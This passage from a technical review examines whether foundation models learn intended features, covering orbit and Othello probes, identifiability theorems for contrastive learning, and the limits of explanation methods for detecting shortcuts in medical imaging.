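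A model can also predict the next token very well and still learn something other than what its developers hoped. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's laws explain those ellipses and also apply to other problems, such as calculating forces.

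Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which served as tokens. On new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe, in which they fine-tuned copies of the model on many small artificial datasets and examined how each copy generalised. In every dataset, the output depended only on the state, which for an orbit consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. If the model has learned to organise orbits by state, the copies should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states.

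For a world with a finite number of states and yes-or-no outputs, such as a board game, the probe uses two measures:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Here $\hat m_D$ is the model after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the state that input $x$ leads to. R-IB is low if the model treats inputs with the same state differently, and D-IB is low if it treats inputs with different states as the same. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect.

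The orbit model did badly on the version of the probe for continuous states. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity, using thousands of simulated systems, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. For a simple predictor that received the true state, the search recovered Newton's law in all five cases.

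These formulas show that the model's predictions did not follow Newton's law. They are only the best fits the search could find, so the model may not have been calculating cosines.

Models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello nearly always chose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board. Even when the reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The probe also showed that models were more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. These results suggest that next-token training might favour features that the next token depends on, which resembles feature suppression because other features are easier to lose.

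The probe imperfectly predicts how useful a model will be. Pretraining lowered the transformer's D-IB on Othello from 0.84 to 0.62 and left its R-IB at about 0.70. Yet it raised the transformer's accuracy at predicting which player had more pieces from 75 to 96 per cent. A pretrained recurrent network had a higher D-IB (0.80) and a slightly lower R-IB (0.63), but was only 79 per cent accurate on the same task.

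### Objections to the orbit test

One objection is that the model's design made Newton's law hard to learn. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the model that Vafa and colleagues had released. Each of its 7,000 coordinate bins started with its own random representation, so neighbouring positions initially had unrelated representations. Even after training, a linear readout of these representations explained only 86 per cent of the variation in the bins' true coordinates. A model that doesn't represent positions accurately will struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

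Liu and colleagues trained new transformers to predict the coordinates directly, adding noise to the past positions so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the model could use. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in two kinds of quantity a linear probe could explain, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
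|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long history, the model represented orbits much as Kepler did. With only two positions, it represented forces almost perfectly. There is a simple reason for the second result. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity, then

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

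The model already has the two positions, so it only needs to calculate the acceleration. Restricting its history therefore comes close to specifying the calculation.

Liu and colleagues' remedy also benefits from the central mass being the same in every orbit they simulated. The star's mass varied in the data of Vafa and colleagues, and two positions would not be enough to determine it. The remedy may therefore need a longer history in a more realistic setting.

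These results support part of the original criticism, since accurate prediction did not lead a model with a long history to favour Newton's description. But they also show that such a model can learn a coherent alternative, Kepler's description. The models with longer histories made smaller errors, so a developer who selected a model by its predictions would choose Kepler's over Newton's.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*: fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to test. They repeated the orbit experiment and measured the correlation between predicted and true forces on 50 test sets outside the training range. A linear probe on the frozen model reached 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 0.65, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 0.05. After fine-tuning,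 speed and distance were harder to read from the model, but mass was not.

They attribute this partly to narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. That can't fully explain the original result, because Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on thousands of systems with different masses and still did not recover Newton's law.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. For simulated supernovas, Internò and colleagues found that none of their pretrained networks predicted the next state well, and linear probes failed to recover the energy. Fine-tuning a whole network reduced the average error in energy from about 140 to 18 per cent, apparently by teaching it the task from scratch.

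Vafa and colleagues can reasonably respond that a frozen probe shows that information is present, but not that the model relies on it when it learns a new task. The results of Internò and colleagues are more relevant to a user who will freeze the model, and those of Vafa and colleagues to one who plans to fine-tune it on a small dataset.

### Larger models and later training

Failures in small models trained on one puzzle do not establish the limits of current language models. Current models go through several kinds of training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Many also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. For a star graph, this reasoning removes the original difficulty, because a model can first trace the arm backwards and then write the path forwards.

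Large reasoning models can plan well on related tasks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and on an equivalent graph puzzle that never mentions blocks. The model's plans were close to the shortest possible in both. The length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the number of steps, which suggests it worked through the problem systematically. This is strong evidence against a general inability to plan, but we can learn little from it about pretraining alone, because the experiment used the finished model with its reasoning.

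A smaller model did much worse on star graphs. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, solved none of 50 graphs with 25 arms, even with 16 attempts at each. Choosing an arm at random on each attempt would find the right one for about 48 per cent of the graphs. The paper attributes the failure to the model's strong preference for a wrong arm, caused by habits from other path-finding problems that did not suit these graphs. The model had not yet had reinforcement learning on this task, but it had been trained to follow instructions, so pretraining may not be the only cause.

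Separating the two stages requires an experiment in which the model cannot write out its plan. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trains models on star graphs with next-token prediction, using only the final answer as the target. It avoids reinforcement learning because that usually lets models write out their reasoning.

The evidence on physics is weaker. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of gravity at 10 of them. The models had to predict the remaining gravity values without being told what the numbers measured. Most of their predictions were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems. The models had also read about Newton's laws, so the task tested whether they could recognise a known law in unlabelled data rather than whether next-token prediction could discover it.

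In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha describes a single test of whether a model can make a discovery. The test gave ChatGPT Pro simulated observations of the sun and a Mars-like planet, presented as measurements from an electronic circuit. After 67 minutes, the model had considered a description equivalent to circular orbits around the sun but had not found the elliptical orbits. Panchekha concedes that the task may have been too hard, because the prompt did not reveal that the measurements were angles on a sphere.

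## What can be guaranteed about learned content

Experiments show which features a model relied on under the conditions tested. A hospital that builds on an encoder would like a guarantee that also covers untested scans. The main source of such guarantees is identifiability theory, which gives assumptions under which training must recover the true features behind the data, up to a known ambiguity.

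A guarantee about content can mean several things, and a theorem may establish one without the others. Suppose an image $x$ depends on content $c$ and nuisance $n$, and a classifier $q$ is built on the encoder $f$.

- The representation contains the content if some function recovers $c$ from $f(x)$.
- The representation excludes the nuisance if changing $n$ alone never changes $f(x)$.
- The prediction relies on the content if it is accurate and changing $n$ alone never changes $q(f(x))$.

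If an encoder removes a nuisance, such as a copyright tag on horse images, no classifier built on that encoder can respond to it. Capturing the content does not guarantee this, because the encoder may record both the horse and the tag, and a classifier may still rely on the tag.

### Why unlabelled images cannot separate the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without further assumptions, unsupervised training cannot produce the disentangled representations many researchers hoped for. In such a representation, each underlying factor, such as an object's size or colour, has its own part. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many one-to-one ways that make every mixed factor depend on every original one but leave their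 joint distribution unchanged.

Two Gaussian factors are enough to show why. Suppose the severity of a disease, $a$, and the exposure of the scan, $b$, are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees and flipping one axis gives

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}$$

Since $a^2 + b^2 = u^2 + v^2$, the density keeps its form:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(a^2+b^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2}$$

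So $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard Gaussians. If a function $g(a,b)$ produces the scan, then $g\big(\tfrac{u+v}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{u-v}{\sqrt2}\big)$ produces the same scan from $u$ and $v$. Generating scans from severity and exposure therefore gives the same distribution as generating them from $u$ and $v$. But if a patient's severity rises from 1 to 2 while exposure stays at 0, both $u$ and $v$ rise from 0.71 to 1.41. An encoder that separates either pair of factors mixes the other pair, and no method can determine from the scans alone which pair generated them.

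Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the impossibility result holds even with infinite data. The result also doesn't depend on the symmetry of the Gaussian, since the 2019 proof covers uniform distributions too.

The theorem concerns only the separation of factors. An encoder that outputs both $u$ and $v$ loses no information, and a linear probe with a few labelled scans can recover severity as $(u+v)/\sqrt2$. The mixing does harm if the encoder can output only one number, because $u$ alone explains just half of the variation in severity. The proof also assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Most importantly, it allows no inductive biases and no information beyond single images. Real data may have a structure that a suitable network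 favours, and pairs of views add information that single images lack.

In practice, the biases of the methods available in 2019 were not enough to reliably produce disentangled representations. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using six variants of the variational autoencoder. The choice of objective explained only 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. The objective and the strength of its penalty together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. They also found no reliable sign that more disentangled representations reduce the number of labels needed for later tasks, though few of their models were well disentangled.

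### A guarantee from pairs of views

Contrastive learning works with pairs, and its users need to separate content from nuisance more than they need to separate every factor from every other. For this weaker goal there is a positive theorem, which von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved. They split the factors behind an image into content $c$, which is the same in both views, and style $s$, which may change. An encoder $g$ block-identifies the content if

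$$g(x) = h(c)$$

for some invertible function $h$. Because $h$ is invertible, the representation contains all of the content, and because $h$ has no other input, it excludes the style. The encoder may scramble the content factors among themselves.

In the version closest to contrastive learning, the encoder's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

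where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the two views and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs fill their space evenly. InfoNCE approximates this combination when the number of negatives is very large. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- A smooth, invertible function with a smooth inverse turns the factors into the image, so the image reveals every factor.
- The factors are continuous, and their density is smooth and positive almost everywhere.
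- The content is identical in both views.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing, and when it changes, it can take any value close to its old one.
- The encoder is smooth and has exactly as many outputs as there are content dimensions.
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

Content and style need not be independent, and content may even cause style. This improves on theories that require independent factors, because factors can be dependent. For example, fish and the people holding them tend to appear together.

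The proof begins by constructing an encoder that extracts the content and maps it to evenly spread outputs. Its outputs for the two views always match and its entropy is as high as possible, so any other encoder with the lowest loss must also achieve both. If such an encoder depended on style, some small changes of style would change its output. Those changes occur with positive probability, so the outputs for the two views would sometimes differ, which contradicts the perfect match. The output therefore depends on content alone. Because the outputs are evenly spread, $h$ must also be invertible. If $h$ dropped a dimension of the content, the outputs could not fill the space, and if it folded the content smoothly, the outputs would be denser near the fold.

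This seems to contradict Robinson and colleagues' proof that an encoder can reach the lowest contrastive loss while suppressing a feature. The number of encoder outputs explains the difference. In the arrow example, hue and direction both survive the augmentations, so the content has two dimensions, but the encoder's output lies on a circle, which has one. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, encoders with too few outputs learned a mixture of the content factors, and encoders with too many encoded style in the spare ones because this raises the entropy. Nobody knows how many dimensions the content of a chest X-ray has, so a developer cannot choose the number of outputs that the theorem requires.

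With the right number of outputs, the simulations largely agreed with the theorem. A flexible readout explained 98 to 100 per cent of the variation in content. It explained at most 7 per cent of the variation in style when all the factors were independent, 37 per cent when the factors within content and within style were correlated, and 80 per cent when content also partly determined style. If content partly determines style, much of the style can be predicted from the content alone, so a high figure does not necessarily mean that the encoder failed. For the same reason, being able to predict a nuisance factor from a representation with a probe does not show that the encoder responds to that factor.

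### When a hospital tag counts as content

The theorem defines content as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, which may not be what a user wants. Suppose each hospital prints a tag at its own position on its X-rays, and the augmentations never move, hide or distort it. The tag's position is then the same in both views, so it belongs to $c$ alongside the state of the lungs. Since $h$ is invertible, the theorem guarantees that the encoder records this position. The theorem does not prevent a classifier trained on those representations from relying on it.

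The reverse error is also possible. If the augmentations change the colour of a stained tissue slide, the theorem guarantees that the encoder discards the colour, even if pathologists need it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that what the encoder keeps depends on the augmentations, and they advise particular care in medical imaging.

A developer who knows about the tag can move it at random in each view. The tag then counts as style, and under the theorem's other assumptions the encoder must exclude it. The theorem therefore gives a strong guarantee against nuisances that a developer can identify and vary, but not against unnoticed ones.

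Ordinary augmentations do not separate factors this neatly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, with every factor known. They made pairs either by augmenting a picture or by choosing a second scene in which only certain factors differed. The table gives a classifier's accuracy at naming the object (guessing would give 0.14) and the share of the variation in background hue that a readout explained.

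| How the two views differ | Object class | Background hue |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Second scene with new hues | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Second scene with new positions | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The object's class is the same in both views in every row, so the encoder should always record it. With small crops alone, the encoder recorded the background colour perfectly and the class not at all. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute such failures to shortcuts. For example, distorting an image creates colour combinations that no scene in the dataset could have, and the encoder can use any regularity that survives in them. The theorem's assumptions fail in this case even though both views share the class, which is the feature a user would care about.

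### Theorems with weaker assumptions

The strict division into factors that never change and factors that may change is itself unrealistic, because a crop can alter an object's position a lot and its apparent colour a little. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, let every factor change by its own amount. In their model, the factors $z^+$ of the second view follow

$$p(z^+ \mid z) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_j \lambda_j (z_j^+ - z_j)^2\Big)$$

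where a large $\lambda_j$ means that factor $j$ barely changes. Their modified loss learns a weight for each output to match these amounts. They prove that it recovers all the factors, up to rotations among those with equal $\lambda_j$, if the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and the image reveals them all.

The theorem also covers hard negatives, in which case the guarantee depends on the difference between $\lambda_j$ for the second view and $\lambda_j$ for the negatives. If a negative resembles the input in some feature as closely as the input's second view does, the difference is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. This agrees with the proof by Robinson and colleagues that an encoder suppresses features that all the negatives share.

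A representation that recovers every factor also recovers the nuisance factors, so this guarantee ensures only that the content is included. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the new loss recovered information that ordinary InfoNCE had lost, but linear probes classified the images less accurately.

Mikulasch and Zenke allow the signal to change at random between observations. Their main theorem, which they checked in the proof language Lean, gives $s = Az + b$ for Gaussian predictions, so a linear readout of the representation $z$ recovers the signal $s$ exactly. The proof does not require the encoder to discard nuisance. If the representation has more dimensions than the signal, the extra dimensions may contain nuisance, as they sometimes did in the experiments. When lighting and background were the signal, a linear readout could explain up to 64 per cent of the variation in one coordinate of the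 object's position.

The result also depends on how training estimates entropy. In a simulation with 20 signal dimensions, a linear readout recovered 98 and 99 per cent of the variation from encoders trained with two of the estimators, but only 44 and 67 per cent from encoders trained with two others. The training objective was the same in all four cases, so a proof about the objective is not enough to establish what a particular implementation will learn.

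*Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) goes further and separates individual factors by breaking the symmetry behind the impossibility theorem. The developer gives each training image its own augmentation strength $s$ and records it. Suppose severity has variance $e^{s}$ across augmented views of the same scan, and exposure has variance $e^{2s}$. At $s = 0$ the variances are equal, and the mixtures $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated across the views. At $s = 1$ the variances are 2.72 and 7.39, and $u$ and $v$ have a correlation of −0.46. The original factors are uncorrelated at every strength, so comparing correlations at different strengths distinguishes them from the mixtures.

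Smith proves that training can recover each factor, up to order, scale and shift, if every factor responds differently to the recorded strengths of the augmentations. Factors that respond alike stay mixed together. The developer therefore needs augmentations that affect the factors in different ways, which takes considerable knowledge of what the factors are. Smith's image experiments use simple shapes with known positions and sizes. Shifting a shape is easy, but varying the severity of a disease in an X-ray is much harder.

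In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that LeJEPA recovers independent Gaussian factors up to a rotation. They also prove that no other distribution gives this linear guarantee in the class of worlds they study.

| Theorem | What may change between views | What training recovers | Does it exclude nuisance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Style only | Content, as a block | Yes, with the right number of outputs |
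| Rusak and colleagues | Every factor, by its own amount | All factors, up to rotations within groups | No |
| Mikulasch and Zenke | Signal and nuisance | The signal, by a linear readout | Only with the right number of outputs |
| Smith | Content, by recorded amounts, and style | Individual content factors | Yes |
| Klindt and colleagues | Every factor, by random noise | All factors, up to a rotation | No |

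In every row, the developer's choice of pairs or the natural process that produces them determines what counts as content or signal. None of the theorems derives a user's needs from the data.

### How far the assumptions hold for real models

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that identifiability theory cannot yet explain why self-supervised learning works so well. The theory assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the optimum, and it mostly ignores how networks are initialized and how they learn. It also models augmentations as simple noise on the underlying factors, which does not describe a heavy crop. Reizinger and colleagues call for a research programme, Singular Identifiability Theory, that starts from measurements of real data and training, but they do not offer a new guarantee.

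Standard benchmarks cannot properly test theorems about what an encoder learns. ImageNet accuracy can refute a claim about features that matter for naming objects, but it does not measure whether the encoder records features the labels do not need, such as orientation. An encoder that records more factors may even score slightly lower. A proper test requires large image collections labelled with their true factors, and almost none exist. ImageNet-X, the nearest substitute, has only yes-or-no labels for properties such as unusual pose or lighting.

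Klindt and colleagues used ImageNet-X to test encoders trained on ordinary photographs. Linear probes averaged 67.7 per cent accuracy over nine properties on LeJEPA and 58.9 per cent on the older method DINO. Guessing would give 50 per cent. LeJEPA's result is far from the near-perfect recovery in simulations, and yes-or-no labels can't show whether a representation is a rotation of the true factors.

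LeJEPA recovered the joint angles of a simulated two-joint robot arm much less well when the assumptions failed. Its representation explained up to 95 per cent of the variation in the angles when they were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, but overall recovery never exceeded 50 per cent when they came from the movements of an arm trained to reach targets. Those movements broke several assumptions at once, so the drop is not due to the distribution alone. Klindt and colleagues accept that observations cannot reveal whether the factors behind real data are Gaussian. They prove that recovery degrades gradually if training falls slightly short of its optimum, but this proof still assumes Gaussian factors.

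Some assumptions conflict with the design of the encoder. Zhang and colleagues considered factors that can take any value and vary by the same amount everywhere, and an encoder whose outputs lie on a sphere, as in SimCLR. They proved that the spread between the representations of two views must vary across the sphere, much as a flat map of the globe distorts some regions more than others. Standard contrastive losses implicitly assume that this spread is the same everywhere.

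*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, which researchers can measure on real models, from structural identifiability, which they cannot. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training runs give the same representation up to a simple transformation, while structural identifiability means that the representation matches the true factors. Testing statistical identifiability takes only two trained models. For two separately trained copies of the small language model Pythia-160M, the best linear map from one representation to the other left an average error of 13 per cent of the representation's diameter. For two ResNet-18 classifiers, the error was 17.5 per cent.

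Agreement between runs is useful evidence that the learned content is stable, but not that it is correct. For example, two runs can agree perfectly because both learned to rely on a hospital's tag. Nelson and colleagues note that a key assumption in earlier work on InfoNCE, that the views vary equally in all directions among the true factors, cannot be checked without knowing those factors.

They also tested a practical consequence on OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. These images differ between plates for technical rather than biological reasons. After the model was trained, the researchers whitened its representations and then applied independent component analysis, which rotates them towards directions that are as independent as possible. They trained classifiers to detect whether a particular gene had been disrupted and tested them on new plates. For the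 gene MTOR, the AUROC was 0.663 with the original representations, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after the rotation. A random rotation gave 0.679, so the choice of directions matters.

This is one of the few tests on a real foundation model, and it measures accuracy under changed conditions, which users care about. But the improvement is modest, and nobody knows the true biological and technical factors well enough to confirm that the method separated them.

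Computer-checked proofs establish that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but whether an encoder trained on real scans satisfies those assumptions remains an open question.

### Can explanation methods supply the missing check?

Explanation methods work on a trained model and need no list of true factors, so they seem well suited to checking the assumptions that theory has to make. BiLRP traces the similarity of two images back to pairs of their pixels. Rotating a representation leaves every dot product unchanged, so the ambiguity between $a, b$ and $u, v$ does not affect this similarity. BiLRP also directly addresses what the model relies on, whereas identifiability theorems cover only the representation.

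An explanation method accounts for particular pairs of images. Suppose a shortcut determines the similarity of 1 per cent of pairs, and an auditor examines 300 random pairs with a perfect explanation method. The auditor has a $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent, chance of missing the shortcut. If the shortcut matters in only one pair in a thousand, the chance rises to 74 per cent. These figures assume that the sample resembles the images the model will later process. If a new hospital uses a marker that is absent from the sample, explaining the sampled pairs will not reveal how the model responds to it.

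Explanation methods are also imperfect. In tests by Clark and colleagues, maps from LRP, the method BiLRP builds on, highlighted a watermark almost equally whether or not the network had learned to use it. A method with this fault can raise false alarms, and its maps are weak evidence of whether a network uses the highlighted feature.

Even an accurate heat map shows only which pixels a model uses, not which property of those pixels. If one hospital's scanner produces sharper images, the lungs will be sharper as well as the corners. A map that highlights the lungs would then look reassuring even if the model relied on the scanner's sharpness. Kauffmann and colleagues avoided this problem for anomaly detectors by splitting the score into coarse (low-frequency) and fine (high-frequency) detail, but they had to decide in advance to examine frequency.

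Erasing part of an image and measuring the effect is a more direct test, but it can miss a shortcut too. Suppose a classifier's score for "horse" is

$$\min(1,\; \text{tag} + \text{shape})$$

where each term is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. On a tagged photograph of a horse, erasing the tag leaves the score at 1, so the tag appears not to matter. On a tagged photograph of a car, the score is also 1, and the classifier is wrong. An auditor who tested only horses would never find the error.

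Explanations are therefore more useful for finding shortcuts than for ruling them out. One convincing case can refute the claim that a model relies only on content, as the garbage-truck logo did for CLIP. A set of heat maps with no apparent shortcut shows only that the auditor recognised none in those images with that method.

A statistical guarantee is feasible once someone has named a possible shortcut. A hospital could draw 300 scans at random from its usual supply, change only the tag on each and compare the classifier's predictions before and after. If no prediction changes, the hospital can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that this edit would change fewer than about 1 per cent of predictions on such scans. The test requires an edit that leaves the rest of the scan intact, and it covers only one classifier, one kind of change and one source of scans. The hospital would have to repeat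 it after retraining the classifier or replacing the scanner.
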